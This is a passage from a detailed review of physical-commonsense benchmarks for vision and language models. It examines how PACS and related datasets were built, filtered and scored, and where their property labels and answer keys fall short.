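| Which would you use to tie your hair up? | Only indirectly: the object must bend and hold | Yes | Knowledge |
| Which would better replace a pillow? | Only indirectly: the object must give way under a head | Yes | Knowledge |
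| If somebody swings both in a sock, which is more likely to hurt a bystander? | Yes, an injury | Arguably, as an improvised weapon | Either |
| Which makes a higher-pitched noise when hit with a metal hammer? | Yes, a sound | No | Intuitive physics |
| Which is more likely to break into pieces when dropped on pavement? | Yes, breakage | No | Intuitive physics |

Four of the five questions are fairly easy to sort, but mostly because of how they are phrased. The last question compares a plastic container with a glass bottle. If it were about which is safer to give a toddler on a stone terrace, it would become a question about use, although the objects, the likely accident and the relevant property would stay the same. The categories therefore help writers think of different kinds of questions, but they don't cleanly separate two kinds of physical knowledge.

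Yu and colleagues present the categories as guidance for question writers. Their description of the released data mentions the relevant properties of each question but no category labels. Neither their paper nor their code repository has separate scores for the two categories.

Without labels or separate scores, readers can't tell how many of the 1,377 questions belong to each category, or whether sound helps more with one than the other. Merlot Reserve's 70.1% is also ambiguous. If the test set were evenly split, a model could get about 70% by scoring 70% on both categories, or by scoring 90% on one and guessing on the other.

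Two people could still sort all 1,377 questions into the categories independently and report how often they agreed, which would also measure how clear the definitions are. If the 1,164 test items split evenly between the categories, a difference in accuracy of more than about five percentage points would probably not be due to chance.

### VKnowU: separate scores with different boundaries

Jiang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *VKnowU*, do report scores by category. Their benchmark has 1,680 multiple-choice questions about 1,249 videos, in eight categories. Four of these are about people, covering matters such as intentions and social relations. The other four are about the physical world:

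- **Intuitive physics** is judging whether an event is physically plausible.
- **Object affordance** is working out what an object could be used for from its appearance and structure.
- **Object material** is identifying what an object is made of.
- **Spatial awareness** is working out positions and directions, such as whether a washing machine is to the left or right of a refrigerator from a given viewpoint.

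Jiang and colleagues built VKnowU from existing datasets. The table shows where the physical items came from and how the best of the 28 models they tested did in each category.

| Category | Source and number of items | Guessing | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intuitive physics | IntPhys 2, 200 | 50.0% | 60.5% (Gemini 3.0 Flash) | 97.5% |
| Object affordance | PACS, 200 | 50.0% | 90.0% (Gemini 3.0 Pro) | 93.5% |
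| Object material | PACS, 190 | 50.0% | 94.2% (Gemini 3.0 Flash) | 96.8% |
| Spatial awareness | VSI-Bench, 193 | 31.9% | 62.7% (InternVL3.5-30B) | 95.4% |

Gemini 3.0 Pro had the highest overall score, 76.3%, compared with 93.0% for people. The gap varied widely by category. The best model was 3.5 points behind people on affordance, which is within the margin of error for 200 items, and 37 points behind on intuitive physics.

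VKnowU separates knowledge of what objects are for from knowledge of what happens to them differently than PACS does. All its intuitive physics items are about detecting impossible events. Its affordance items come from PACS, and at least some are about outcomes, such as which object is more likely to break if it falls from the top of a ladder. Yu and colleagues would call that intuitive physics. The affordance score is therefore closer to an overall PACS score on 200 selected items than to a score for knowledge of uses, so the results don't support the conclusion that models understand what objects are for but not what happens to them.

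The two models' scores are not directly comparable, so the apparent large improvement since Merlot Reserve is uncertain. Jiang and colleagues chose their items from the whole of PACS, including training items with public answers, and kept only 1.5% of them.

Comparing the material and affordance scores is more informative, because both sets of items use PACS objects. Qwen3-VL-8B, a fairly small open model, scored 83.7% on material but only 57.5% on affordance, so it could often identify what an object was made of but not work out what followed from that. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 91.6% and 90.0%. Working out the consequences of an object's material, which AudioCLIP struggled with in 2022, seems to be much less of a problem for the strongest models.

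### Whose knowledge counts as common

Global PIQA shows how much "common" knowledge can depend on language and culture. A glass bottle dropped on pavement is likely to break in any country, but people in some places may not know a particular use for an object.

More than 350 researchers from over 65 countries contributed to the benchmark. The organisers, Chang and colleagues, originally asked for items that an average native speaker could answer about the physical properties of objects. Many submissions were not strictly about physical commonsense, so they broadened the definition to include cultural knowledge and basic facts about the world. They describe this definition as much broader than intuitive physics, by which they mean using mental simulation to predict how objects will behave.

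For the benchmark's non-parallel part, native speakers wrote 100 separate items for each of 136 language varieties, with two options per item. The organisers classed 59.9% of these items as culturally specific, for example because they involved a local dish or holiday, or because the right answer was likely to vary by region. The share was 13% for English and 100% for many other languages, including Korean and Yoruba.

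The parallel part consists of 103 English questions that Chang and colleagues tried to keep free of cultural references. Native speakers checked machine translations of them into 131 language varieties. The organisers dropped one question that depended on the difference between melting and dissolving sugar, because at least 25 of the language varieties use the same verb for both.

Because the parallel questions are the same in every language, differences in scores mostly reflect how well a model handles the language. Gemma 4 31B, the best open model in the study, averaged 88.1% on European languages and 60.5% on sub-Saharan African languages. On Ekpeye, a Nigerian language, no model got more than about a third of the questions right. If a model answers a question correctly in English but wrongly in Ekpeye, it probably has the physical knowledge.

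Comparing scores on the two parts gives some indication of cultural knowledge. In Lingala, a language of central Africa, the best score was 92% on the parallel questions but 72% on the locally written ones. The real difference is larger, because guessing gets 25% on the parallel questions, which have four options, and 50% on the locally written ones, which have two. If a model either knows an answer or guesses, these scores correspond to knowing 89% and 44% of the answers.

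The comparison is rough because each part has only about 100 questions per language and the local questions vary in difficulty. In Isoko, another Nigerian language, the pattern was reversed, with 60% on the parallel questions and 96% on the local ones.

PACS is probably less exposed to this problem than Global PIQA, because many of its questions about use state a physical goal, such as mopping up water, that is the same everywhere. The risk is greater when the goal depends on custom, as in the question of which object would "logically" go at the bottom of a stack. Requiring all annotators to agree does not remove this risk, because annotators who share a custom will agree with one another. Benchmark builders could check for it by giving the same items to annotators in several countries and scoring separately any items on which the groups disagree.

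## How objects are chosen and questions written

The two categories guided the PACS question writers, but the benchmark's content also depends on which objects the writers saw and which of their questions passed later checks. Yu and colleagues built PACS in five steps between July and November 2021.

| Step | What went in | What came out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collecting videos | The top 200 search results for each of 18 materials | More than 10,000 short clips |
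| 2. Filtering clips | 6,700 of those clips | 1,526 clips with one object each, forming 2,289 pairs |
| 3. Writing questions | 242 pairs of objects | 1,377 questions |
| 4. Reusing questions | The 1,377 questions and the other 2,047 pairs | 26,611 combinations of a question and a pair |
| 5. Checking agreement | The combinations that annotators had answered, plus the original items from step 3 | 13,400 items |

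### Step 1: collecting videos by material

The objects in PACS come from ASMR videos on YouTube, in which people tap, scratch or bend things to make sounds that viewers find pleasant. These videos have clear sound and often show objects that people rarely handle. For each material, Yu and colleagues searched for a phrase such as "ASMR wax no talking", with an extra term to exclude videos of people eating. They took the first 200 results of up to three hours each.

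The list of materials started with 10, using a standard list of recycling categories as a guide. Eight more that kept turning up were added after some clips had been labelled. The final list was wood, plant, foam, paper, cardboard, leather, textiles, metal, plastic, wax, clay, rubber, stone, concrete, minerals, ceramic, glass and slime.

Software then divided each video at its cuts, discarded shots shorter than four seconds and split the rest into clips of about five to ten seconds. A sound classifier removed clips that seemed to contain talking, music or silence. To avoid showing the same object repeatedly, Yu and colleagues also spaced out clips from the same video, by at least five minutes in short videos and ten in the longest.

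This source limits which objects the questions can cover. Nearly every object in PACS is something a person can handle in front of a microphone, so large appliances, vehicles and rivers are unlikely to appear. The rule against silence may also make very soft things, such as cotton wool, less likely to appear because they make little noise.

### Step 2: favouring objects that are hard to identify

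Many of the clips showed the same household objects. Yu and colleagues wanted fewer of these, since a single image is often enough to identify them. To find less obvious objects, they had two trained annotators work through 6,700 clips. For each clip, the annotator did three things:

1. Look at the middle frame and draw a box around the object that the person seems to be handling.
2. Choose the object's material or materials from the list, or type in another, and give a confidence score from 1 to 5.
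3. Watch the whole clip with sound, then choose the materials and give a confidence score again.

A clip was kept only if the annotator changed their answer about the material or became more confident in it. Annotators also rejected clips with faults such as heavy blur, and clips where they had drawn the box around the wrong object. In total, 1,526 clips (23%) passed.

Objects like the plastic lemon are more likely to pass the test, because an annotator who took it for foam could hear a hard tap and change their answer to plastic. A metal spoon would usually fail, because the annotator would recognise the metal at once and learn nothing more from the video.

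The test measures how much a clip adds to what one frame shows about an object's material, which is only a rough guide to how unusual the object is. An ordinary mug could pass if a hand hid most of it in the middle frame. When Yu and colleagues compared AudioCLIP on PACS with CLIP, a similar model without sound, some of the objects on which AudioCLIP did much better were partly or fully hidden in the frame.

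The test can also reject a useful object. Suppose a video shows somebody shaking a steel flask, and the sound reveals that it is full. That information matters for any question about the flask's weight, but an annotator who was already certain that the flask was steel would give the same answer twice, so the test would reject the clip.

Wang, Duan and colleagues (2023) chose common objects instead for *NEWTON*, a text-only benchmark of object properties. They started from collections of 3D models and removed uncommon or abstract categories and things that people can't pick up or move, which left about 700 household objects. Common objects suit a test that gives only an object's name, since the name of an obscure object may mean little even to people. A text-only test doesn't involve perception, whereas a wrong answer in PACS may come from failing to recognise the object.

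#### The formula for balancing materials

Yu and colleagues did not choose the 6,700 clips evenly from the 18 searches. They tried to favour materials that were still rare among the objects they had accepted. If *m*ᵢ is the number of accepted objects of material *i*, and *n* is the sum of these counts over all 18 materials, they give the probability of picking a clip from the search for material *i* as:

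(*n* − 2*m*ᵢ) / (*n*² − 2*n*)

This can't be right as printed, because the 18 probabilities don't add up to 1. The numerators add up to 18*n* − 2*n* = 16*n*, since the counts *m*ᵢ add up to *n*. The denominator is *n*(*n* − 2), so the total is 16/(*n* − 2). With *n* = 1,000, that is only 1.6%.

Dividing by 16*n* instead would make the probabilities add up to 1. The printed denominator may be a notation error, since the correct denominator for *k* materials, *n*(*k* − 2), becomes *n*² − 2*n* if *k* is replaced by *n*. The error may not have affected the dataset, because the printed formula has the right proportions and sampling software often rescales such weights automatically.

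Even the corrected formula does little for rare materials. Picking evenly among the 18 searches would give each a 5.6% chance of supplying the next clip. Under the formula, if plastic made up 26% of the count, its search would have a 3.0% chance. The search for a material at 6% would have a 5.5% chance, and the search for a material with no objects would have only a 6.3% chance.

Yu and colleagues report that the rebalancing changed the final mix only slightly. They say this is because a search for one material often finds objects made of another. For example, a video about slime might mostly show a plastic tub. The table compares each group's share of the search terms with its share of the objects in PACS.

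| Material group | Share of the 18 search terms | Share of objects |
|---|---|---|
| Plastic | 6% | 26% |
| Metal | 6% | 13% |
| Wood and plant | 11% | 11% |
| Glass and ceramic | 11% | 10% |
| Paper and cardboard | 11% | 8% |
| Leather and textiles | 11% | 8% |
| Foam | 6% | 6% |
| Stone, concrete and minerals | 17% | 6% |
| Rubber | 6% | 5% |
| Other, including wax, clay and slime | 17% | 5% |

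Plastic objects are more than four times as common in PACS as they would be if the objects were split evenly among the search terms. Even so, searching by material probably made the dataset more varied than a random sample of household objects. For example, Yu and colleagues say that wax and foam are more common in the dataset than in real life.

#### Pairing the objects

Yu and colleagues divided the 1,526 objects into 1,224 for training, 150 for validation and 152 for testing. They then paired each object at random with three others from the same group. Since each pair uses two objects, this makes 1,526 × 3 ÷ 2 = 2,289 pairs.

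Random pairing mostly produces large contrasts. If every object belonged to only one of the groups in the table, about 14% of pairs would match in material. A model will therefore compare a metal object with a cloth one more often than with another kind of metal object, which makes many of the comparisons easier.

### Step 3: writing the questions

The question writers worked through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. To qualify, each wrote three trial questions covering at least three physical properties. The first author graded these from 1 to 4 and accepted the 23 people who averaged at least 3.

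Five writers saw each of the 242 pairs chosen for this step. Each writer could write one or two questions about a pair and had to name at least one relevant property for every question. The instructions explained the two categories, gave examples involving six properties, and encouraged questions in which objects interact.

Question writers were not allowed to ask directly about a property, as in "Which object is larger?", and had to describe a situation instead. One example is "Which object could be manipulated to cover the entirety of the other object?" To answer it, a model has to work out that size and flexibility both matter, then judge both properties for the two objects. The average question is 16.6 words long.

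Banning direct questions makes items harder, but it also makes mistakes harder to interpret. A model that gets the covering question wrong may have misjudged the objects' sizes or failed to identify size as relevant. For NEWTON, Wang and colleagues wrote some templates that ask directly how brittle or stiff an object is, and others that describe a situation, such as packing a backpack and deciding what goes at the bottom. GPT-4 did well on the situations but was less consistent than people on the direct questions. PACS cannot detect this difference because it bans direct questions.

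The 23 writers contributed 1,377 questions, an average of about 60 each. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied what happens when a few people write most of a dataset. They trained a language model on three text datasets and tested it on questions by people whose work was not in the training data. On OpenBookQA, one of the three, accuracy was up to 23 percentage points lower than on a random split of the same size. In two of the datasets, adding a small share of a prolific writer's examples to the training data raised accuracy on that writer's other examples by 10 to 20 points, so those examples weren't simply harder.

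Geva and colleagues recommend using different writers for training and test questions. Yu and colleagues separated the videos and reserved some questions for testing, but they don't describe separating the writers. Having the same writers for both sets would probably matter less in PACS than in OpenBookQA, where the writers also wrote the answer options and their habits could reveal the right one. In PACS, the options are videos, and the same question can have different answers for different pairs, so a writer's habits are more likely to narrow the range of situations in the benchmark than to reveal the answers.

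### Step 4: reusing questions on new pairs

In a trial of the next step, two in-house annotators reviewed all the questions, corrected small grammatical errors and removed bad questions. Yu and colleagues then randomly assigned 13 of the remaining 1,377 questions to each of the 2,047 pairs that nobody had written about. Annotators answered each question for its new pair or marked it as irrelevant.

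Reusing questions changes what the benchmark tests. In step 3, a writer looked at two objects and thought of a question that suited them, but nobody chose the question for the pair in step 4. This explains odd combinations such as the straw and the piece of paper for tying up hair. At most 1,377 of the final items can be original combinations, so about nine in ten come from reuse.

Assigning objects to questions at random also produces some questions that don't make sense. For example, the question about swinging both objects in a sock is irrelevant if one is a laptop, which wouldn't fit. General questions, such as which object would make a louder noise when dropped, suit almost any pair.

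Some questions appear with only one pair of objects and others with more than 20, so reuse probably gives general questions more weight than specific ones. For example, a model that is good at judging which object makes a louder noise will gain points each time a question about noise is reused.

Yu and colleagues state that each question was used with 10.8 pairs on average, but 13,400 items divided by 1,377 questions is about 9.7. The higher figure would require about 14,900 items, so it may date from before the final check, though the paper doesn't explain the difference. Their other average, 5.86 questions per pair, matches the published totals to within rounding.

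A model could succeed on reused questions by learning their answers during training. To guard against this, Yu and colleagues reserved 119 questions for the test set and 146 for the validation set. Other questions can appear in both training and test items, but always with different objects.

The test set also reuses objects. It has 1,164 items but only 152 objects, and each object appears in about 15 items. A model that mistakes a ceramic vase for plastic may therefore get several of the vase's items wrong. This makes the uncertainty in a model's score larger than it would be for 1,164 unrelated items, so a small difference between two models' scores is weaker evidence that one model is better.

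### Step 5: keeping only unanimous items

In the last step, two more annotators answered every remaining item, and Yu and colleagues kept an item only if both new answers matched the original. They don't say how many items this removed, but steps 4 and 5 together removed at least half of the 26,611 combinations, either because an annotator found the question irrelevant or because annotators disagreed.

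Requiring three people to agree on an answer mainly removes close comparisons. If a share *p* of people would choose the first object, three people answering independently all agree with probability *p*³ + (1 − *p*)³.

| Share of people who prefer one object | Chance that three agree | Chance that five would agree |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 70% | 37% | 17% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% |

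Even though the filter requires unanimous agreement, it would pass a quarter of the questions on which annotators are equally likely to choose either answer, and the answer marked as correct would be arbitrary. The real share is probably lower, because annotators could reject some of these questions as irrelevant or unanswerable. Requiring five annotators to agree would let far fewer of them through, but would also remove more questions on which nearly everybody agrees.

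A unanimity rule can remove many examples. For the dataset in *Physically Grounded Vision-Language Models for Robotic Manipulation*, three people labelled each crowdsourced example. When comparing two objects, they could answer "about equal" or "unclear". All three agreed on only 58.1% of the examples, although at least two agreed on 93.7%. These examples were harder than average because the researchers had already labelled many obvious ones automatically and made sure that in 20% of the sampled pairs, both objects came from the same category. PACS has no such quota and no "equal" option, so it provides less information about how well a model handles similar objects.

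NEWTON required at least three of four annotators to agree on an object's property. Wang and colleagues then dropped every object that people had placed in the middle of a three-point scale. A question about brittleness will therefore contrast objects that shatter easily with objects that withstand most impacts.

#### What the filter does to scores

Filtering for agreement usually makes a test easier. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) examines the reverse process, in which researchers remove the examples that are easy for models. It reports that the first examples removed had consistently high agreement among annotators, while those left after filtering with stronger models had lower agreement. The remaining examples might have been difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and agreement rates alone could not distinguish these cases. Requiring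 annotators to agree unanimously removes all three kinds. Removing ambiguous and mislabelled items improves a benchmark, but losing difficult items with a definite answer makes it less able to distinguish strong models.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that in text labelling, the average agreement between 13 language models and a human annotator fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on texts that people disagreed on. Part of this drop is unavoidable, since no model can agree with everybody when people disagree. The result still suggests that a model's PACS score would fall if the disputed items were put back, although the size of the drop may differ for videos of objects.

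Annotators can also agree on an answer when two objects barely differ in the property being compared. One PACS question asks whether a plastic object or a small piece of styrofoam would take longer to decompose. Yu and colleagues note that the two materials take about the same time, but that annotators could confidently choose the styrofoam. The filter removes comparisons that people find close, which may not be the ones where the measured difference is small.

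Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, object more generally to treating human common sense as uniform. They had 2,046 people judge 4,407 everyday statements and found wide disagreement. For example, nearly half rejected the saying "Eighty percent of success is showing up". People probably agree more about whether a vase will break than about sayings, but we can't tell how much more from the published PACS items, because the filter has already removed the disagreements.

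Yu and colleagues saved the items they rejected. Researchers with access to them could collect more answers for each one and separate the nonsensical questions from the close comparisons. They could then test whether a model is less confident on the items people disagree on, instead of scoring it against a single right answer.

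## What size, weight, hardness and strength mean, and where the right answers come from

Agreement among annotators means little unless they understand words such as "hard" and "strong" in the same way. In everyday use, each word covers several quantities that physicists keep separate, and the ranking of two objects can reverse from one quantity to another.

### What the properties mean

| Property | In physics and engineering | What people usually mean | Objects that show the difference |
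|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Length, surface area or volume | Whichever of these matters in the situation | A broom is longer than a bucket, but the bucket takes up more room |
| Weight | The force of gravity on an object | How heavy it is to lift, or sometimes how heavy it is for its size (density) | A large block of packing foam can weigh more than a steel spoon |
| Hardness | Resistance to scratching or permanent denting | How little something gives when pressed | A rubber eraser gives more than a candle, but a fingernail marks the candle |
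| Strength | The stress a material can take before it fails | How difficult an object is to break | Polypropylene and glass fail at similar stresses, but only the glass shatters when dropped |
| Flexibility | Low resistance to bending | How far something bends without breaking | Aluminium is stiffer than plastic, but kitchen foil bends more easily than a plastic ruler |

People often confuse density with weight. A four-litre block of packing foam weighs roughly 100 grams and a steel spoon about 40 grams, so the answer to "Which is heavier to carry?" is the foam. But the answer to "Which would sink?" is the spoon, because steel is about 300 times as dense as the foam, which floats in water.

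Flexibility depends on shape as well as material. A flat strip's resistance to bending is proportional to the stiffness of its material times the cube of its thickness, so a strip half as thick takes one-eighth of the force to bend by the same amount. Kitchen foil bends easily because it is thin, even though aluminium is about 20 times as stiff as the plastic in a ruler.

Engineers measure strength as a stress, the force on a material divided by the area that carries it (*σ* = *F*/*A*). A rod with twice the diameter has four times the area and can hold four times the load, although its material is no stronger. A question about whether a chair would hold somebody's weight is about load, so a thick piece of weak material may be a better answer than a thin piece of strong material.

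Questions about hardness and strength can have opposite answers. The edge of a coin would scratch a food container made of polypropylene, a common plastic, but not a glass bottle, so glass is the harder material. If somebody drops both on pavement, however, the bottle breaks. A model that takes "hard" to mean "difficult to break" would therefore choose the container when asked which object is harder.

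The engineering definition of strength doesn't explain this result either. Ordinary glass and polypropylene both fail at a stress of some tens of megapascals when pulled slowly. They differ much more in toughness, the energy a material absorbs before it breaks. Glass stretches by only about a tenth of a percent before it cracks, whereas polypropylene can stretch by 10% or more and absorbs far more of the impact. So when a PACS question writer names strength as the property that matters in a question about dropping a bottle, the word probably covers toughness as well.

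### The swap test

In the PACS swap test, a property is relevant if exchanging it between the two objects would change the answer. Yu and colleagues give question writers the example of a plastic container and a glass bottle dropped from head height onto pavement. The bottle is more likely to break into pieces. Strength is relevant here but size is not, as with the vase and the ball of paper.

Weight is a less obvious case, which the instructions don't cover. Suppose the bottle weighs 400 grams, the container weighs 50 grams and both fall 1.7 metres. They land with about 6.7 and 0.8 joules of energy (mass × *g* × height). If their weights were swapped, the bottle would land with only 0.8 joules, the same as if the original bottle had fallen 21 centimetres, and it might survive. But the heavier plastic container would probably survive too, and the bottle would still be more likely to break.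 Weight is therefore not relevant by the swap test, even though it strongly affects whether the bottle breaks. The test identifies the properties that decide a comparison, which may be only some of the causes of the event.

#### When two properties decide together

The test gives less stable results when an answer depends on two properties at once. One example is asking which object takes more force to push across a table. That force is the object's weight multiplied by a friction coefficient, which is higher when the object's surface grips the table.

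The table below compares a rubber block and a plastic box. The block weighs 10 newtons (about one kilogram) and has a friction coefficient of 0.8, while the box has a coefficient of 0.2. Only the box's weight changes between rows, and the block takes more force to move in every row.

| Weight of the box | Force as they are (block, box) | After exchanging weights | After exchanging friction | Relevant property |
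|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 N | 8.0 N, 1.0 N | 4.0 N, 2.0 N: same answer | 2.0 N, 4.0 N: answer changes | Friction |
| 2.5 N | 8.0 N, 0.5 N | 2.0 N, 2.0 N: tie | 2.0 N, 2.0 N: tie | Unclear |
| 1 N | 8.0 N, 0.2 N | 0.8 N, 2.0 N: answer changes | 2.0 N, 0.8 N: same answer | Weight |

The relevant property is the one on which the objects differ by the larger ratio. The block's friction coefficient is always four times the box's, so weight becomes the relevant property once the block is more than four times as heavy as the box. In the middle row, the two ratios are equal, so the test can't identify a single relevant property. One question writer might reasonably label that item "weight", another "friction" and a third both.

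Relevance therefore depends on the pair of objects as well as the question. Most PACS items combine an existing question with a new pair, but question writers named the relevant properties while looking at the original pair. Yu and colleagues release these labels for each question, not for each item, and don't describe checking them against the new pairs. A question labelled "weight" for one pair may depend mainly on friction for another.

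To calculate a model's accuracy on hardness, for example, Yu and colleagues include every item whose question has that label. Some of these items probably depend on another property, so a low score on hardness is not clear evidence that a model misjudges how hard things are. The scores for individual properties are still useful as rough guides.

### Where the right answers come from

The meaning of a property also depends on where a benchmark's correct answers come from. The answers in PACS are the ones annotators agreed on after watching the videos. In *Can Language Models Understand Physical Concepts?* (2023), Li, Xu and colleagues used published figures for many of the comparisons in VEC, their text-only benchmark. People who handled the objects labeled PhysiCLeAR, the dataset in *Octopi* (2024). For *Physion++* (2023), Tung, Ding and colleagues set the objects' properties themselves in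 a simulator.

For a fifth benchmark, PhysObjects, people compared household objects in pictures. Gao, Sarkar and colleagues used this dataset to improve a robot planner.

| Benchmark | Source of the right answers | Closest property to hardness | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| VEC | Published weights and hardness scores | Resistance to scratching | A published figure may not match everyday use of the word |
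| PhysiCLeAR | People who felt the objects | How easily a surface gives when pressed | Broad categories hide smaller differences |
| PhysObjects | People who saw pictures, plus automatic labels | How easily an object changes shape | Looks can mislead |
| PACS | Agreement among people who watched videos | Whatever the annotators understand by it | Annotators can share a mistake |
| Physion++ | Values set in a simulator | How much an object deforms | Simulated objects may not behave like real ones |

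#### What "harder" means

VEC has 1,016 items on hardness. Each names two things and a relation, such as "talc, softer than, titanium", and the model judges whether the relation is true. Li and colleagues define hardness as resistance to localised plastic deformation, or permanent denting. But they use Mohs scores from Wikipedia, which rank minerals from 1 (talc) to 10 (diamond) by which ones scratch which. Scratching and denting give similar rankings for most minerals and metals, so the difference between the definition and the scores probably affects few answers.

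The mismatch with the sense of touch is more serious. Li and colleagues note that people can feel how hard a material is with their fingers, yet one of their examples is that a pearl is softer than glass. This is true on the Mohs scale, but both feel completely rigid, and someone holding one in each hand could not tell which was softer without trying to scratch them.

PhysiCLeAR labels hardness in the everyday sense. An object is soft if a little force compresses it, moderately hard if it takes moderate force, and hard if even a large force doesn't compress it. Under this definition, a pearl and a piece of glass are both hard. A rubber eraser would be softer than a candle because it compresses more under a thumb, even though a fingernail leaves a lasting mark only on the candle.

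PhysiCLeAR contains 408 touch-sensor recordings of 74 everyday objects. Three annotators labelled each recording while they had the object in front of them, and the average of their labels became the final label. On a reliability scale where 1 is perfect, these averages scored 0.89 for hardness, 0.98 for roughness and 0.79 for bumpiness. A single annotator would be less reliable, at about 0.74 for hardness. People evidently agree fairly well, but not perfectly, about how hard things feel, even with only three categories.

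These categories also leave out strength. One test scenario in *Octopi* is to choose an object for breaking thin ice on a car, and hardness is the only property listed as relevant. A hollow glass Christmas bauble and a stone would both count as hard because neither can be compressed by hand, and the dataset has no label that would separate them, even though the bauble would shatter before the ice did.

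A model could therefore do well on one of these tests and badly on the other. VEC requires it to know which materials scratch which, and much of that knowledge is available in reference tables, while PhysiCLeAR requires it to judge from the sensor's images how far a surface gives way.

The VEC results suggest that a model's score can depend heavily on which property is tested. BLIP, a model trained on images and text, got 83.9% of the mass items right but only 56.9% of the hardness items, where guessing gives 50%. One possible reason is that image captions use "hard" in its everyday sense, which is a poor guide to Mohs scores. But the larger version of CLIP, a similar kind of model, scored 73.2% on mass and 69.6% on hardness, so this explanation doesn't fit every model.

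#### Weighing objects or judging by eye

Weight is less ambiguous because a scale can measure it. VEC's 654 mass items use an existing dataset of objects with recorded weights. PhysObjects annotators instead judged which object looked heavier, and a picture cannot show whether a closed milk carton is full. Their labels are therefore closer to what a robot could estimate from a camera image than to what it would measure by lifting the object, which is closer to what VEC's labels record.

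A recorded weight is still the weight of one particular product. The objects in VEC's source data range from a red Lego brick weighing 0.026 pounds (12 grams) to a drill weighing 2.664 pounds (1.2 kilograms), but many drills weigh twice as much. Because the model gets only the objects' names, it has to estimate what a typical example weighs. An item comparing a drill with another object is fair only if nearly every drill is heavier than nearly every example of that object.

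Size is harder to settle with a single measurement. VEC has 500 items on size and another 500 on height, which Li and colleagues took from an earlier dataset. Separating height from size avoids some ambiguity, since a floor lamp is taller than a washing machine but takes up less room. But "larger" could still refer to length, surface area or volume. That ambiguity doesn't affect one of the published examples, which compares an ant and a bird, because the bird is larger by every measure.

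### How minimum gaps remove difficult comparisons

Li and colleagues kept a mass comparison only if the two weights differed by more than one pound (454 grams). This rule makes the answers more reliable, because small differences between products are unlikely to reverse them, but it also removes most of the difficult comparisons. If the weights were spread evenly between the Lego brick and the drill, only about 39% of random pairs would differ by more than a pound.

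The rule also excludes some easy comparisons. An apple is about 15 times as heavy as a Lego brick, but VEC could not include the pair because their weights differ by well under a pound. It could include a 1.2-pound object and a 2.3-pound object, although one is less than twice as heavy as the other.

Li and colleagues justify the gap with the Weber–Fechner laws, but under Weber's law the smallest difference people notice is roughly a fixed proportion of the weight, not a fixed number of pounds. Given the range of weights in the source data, the heavier object in any VEC pair must be at least 1.6 times as heavy as the lighter one. Requiring only that ratio would keep all the current pairs and add many comparisons between light objects, including the apple and the brick.

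For hardness, Li and colleagues say only that the gap is large enough for people to understand. A fixed gap in Mohs scores would be difficult to interpret anyway, because the scale only ranks minerals by hardness. Diamond is one step above corundum, the mineral in rubies and sapphires, but several times as hard by other measures.

Large gaps don't guarantee high scores. OPT-175B, the largest text-only model that Li and colleagues tested, scored 85.5% on what objects are made of but 50.2% on mass. Its mass score barely changed between prompts, which suggests that it nearly always gave the same wording a higher probability, whatever the objects were. The result may partly reflect the method, since they compared the probabilities the model gave to a true sentence and its opposite instead of asking it a question. OPT-175B is also far behind the models of late 2026.

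A minimum gap limits what a high score shows. A model that scores 95% on VEC's mass items can usually tell which object is heavier when the difference is at least a pound, but it may be guessing on closer pairs. Benchmark builders could report accuracy separately for several sizes of gap to show where a model's judgment starts to fail. They could also keep close comparisons by offering an "about equal" option, as PhysObjects does.

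### Right answers from a simulator

Physion++ doesn't require objects to differ by a minimum amount, because the simulator calculates what happens in every scene. Tung and colleagues test four properties: mass, friction, deformability and elasticity (how well an object bounces). The model has to predict whether a red object will hit a yellow one after the video ends.

An interaction early in the video, such as one domino knocking into another, reveals the relevant property, which the objects' appearance doesn't show. In many scenes, a curtain then hides the objects while they move to new positions. When the curtain opens, the model has to apply what the earlier interaction revealed.

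Tung and colleagues built the scenes in pairs that look identical at the start of the prediction phase. For example, a domino hit by another might be light enough to fall onto the yellow target in one scene but too heavy to topple in the other. This resembles the PACS swap test, except that one object's property changes instead of two objects exchanging properties, and the outcome is simulated rather than imagined by a question writer. A model that ignores the hidden property will predict the same outcome for both scenes and get exactly one right. The test set has 96 pairs for each property.

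People were right about Tung and colleagues' simulated scenes only about 60% of the time, compared with 96.3% for majority answers to PACS items with sound. Much of this difference arises because PACS kept only items on which annotators agreed, whereas Tung and colleagues kept their scenes regardless of how people answered. Motion in a simulated scene can also depend on differences in speed or position too small to judge by eye.

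In some scenes, fewer than a third of people gave the right answer. An answer key based on majority vote would have marked the wrong answer as correct in these scenes. Some of these results may be due to chance, because each scene received only about six to eight answers. If everyone had guessed, fewer than a third of the answers would have been right in more than a tenth of scenes.

The video models did better than people on these difficult scenes, but this is weak evidence of better understanding. Tung and colleagues chose the scenes because people did badly on them, so even a model that guessed would probably score higher than people.

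A simulator can establish the right answer, but it doesn't show why a model gets it wrong. The model DPI-Net scored only 60.2% overall, even though it received the objects' true positions and properties as input. It did much better on mass (75.9%) than on friction (52.5%). Since DPI-Net didn't have to infer any property from a video, its mistakes must come from predicting the motion. Other models could correctly infer that a domino is heavy and still fail for the same reason.

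### When the answer key is wrong

When annotators share a belief, a benchmark can treat it as a physical fact. In the PACS item on decomposition, styrofoam is marked correct because annotators chose it, although the other object would last about as long. Merlot Reserve chose the other object both with and without sound, and Yu and colleagues suggest that models may lack the flexibility to answer as people do. But if both objects take about the same time to decompose, neither choice is evidence of good or bad physical knowledge.

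Yu and colleagues don't appear to treat this as a mistake. Their datasheet, a standard set of questions and answers about the dataset, lists no known errors. The item is valid if physical commonsense means what most people believe about objects. But they built PACS to help make AI safe to use in the real world, and for that purpose a model shouldn't gain points for repeating a popular mistake.

The human baseline can't reveal this kind of error. The ten people who took the PACS test had qualified to answer reused questions by scoring above 80% on trial items, although none had worked on the videos in their test. They probably shared the beliefs behind the answer key, including any mistaken ones. Their score of 96.3% shows that similar annotators agree on the answers, but not that the answers are physically correct.

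#### Evidence from textbook physics tests

Answer keys written by experts can also be unreliable. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists check six text-only benchmarks of advanced physics problems. On four of them, physics PhD students reviewed 250 questions where the original graders had rejected GPT-5.6-Sol's answers.

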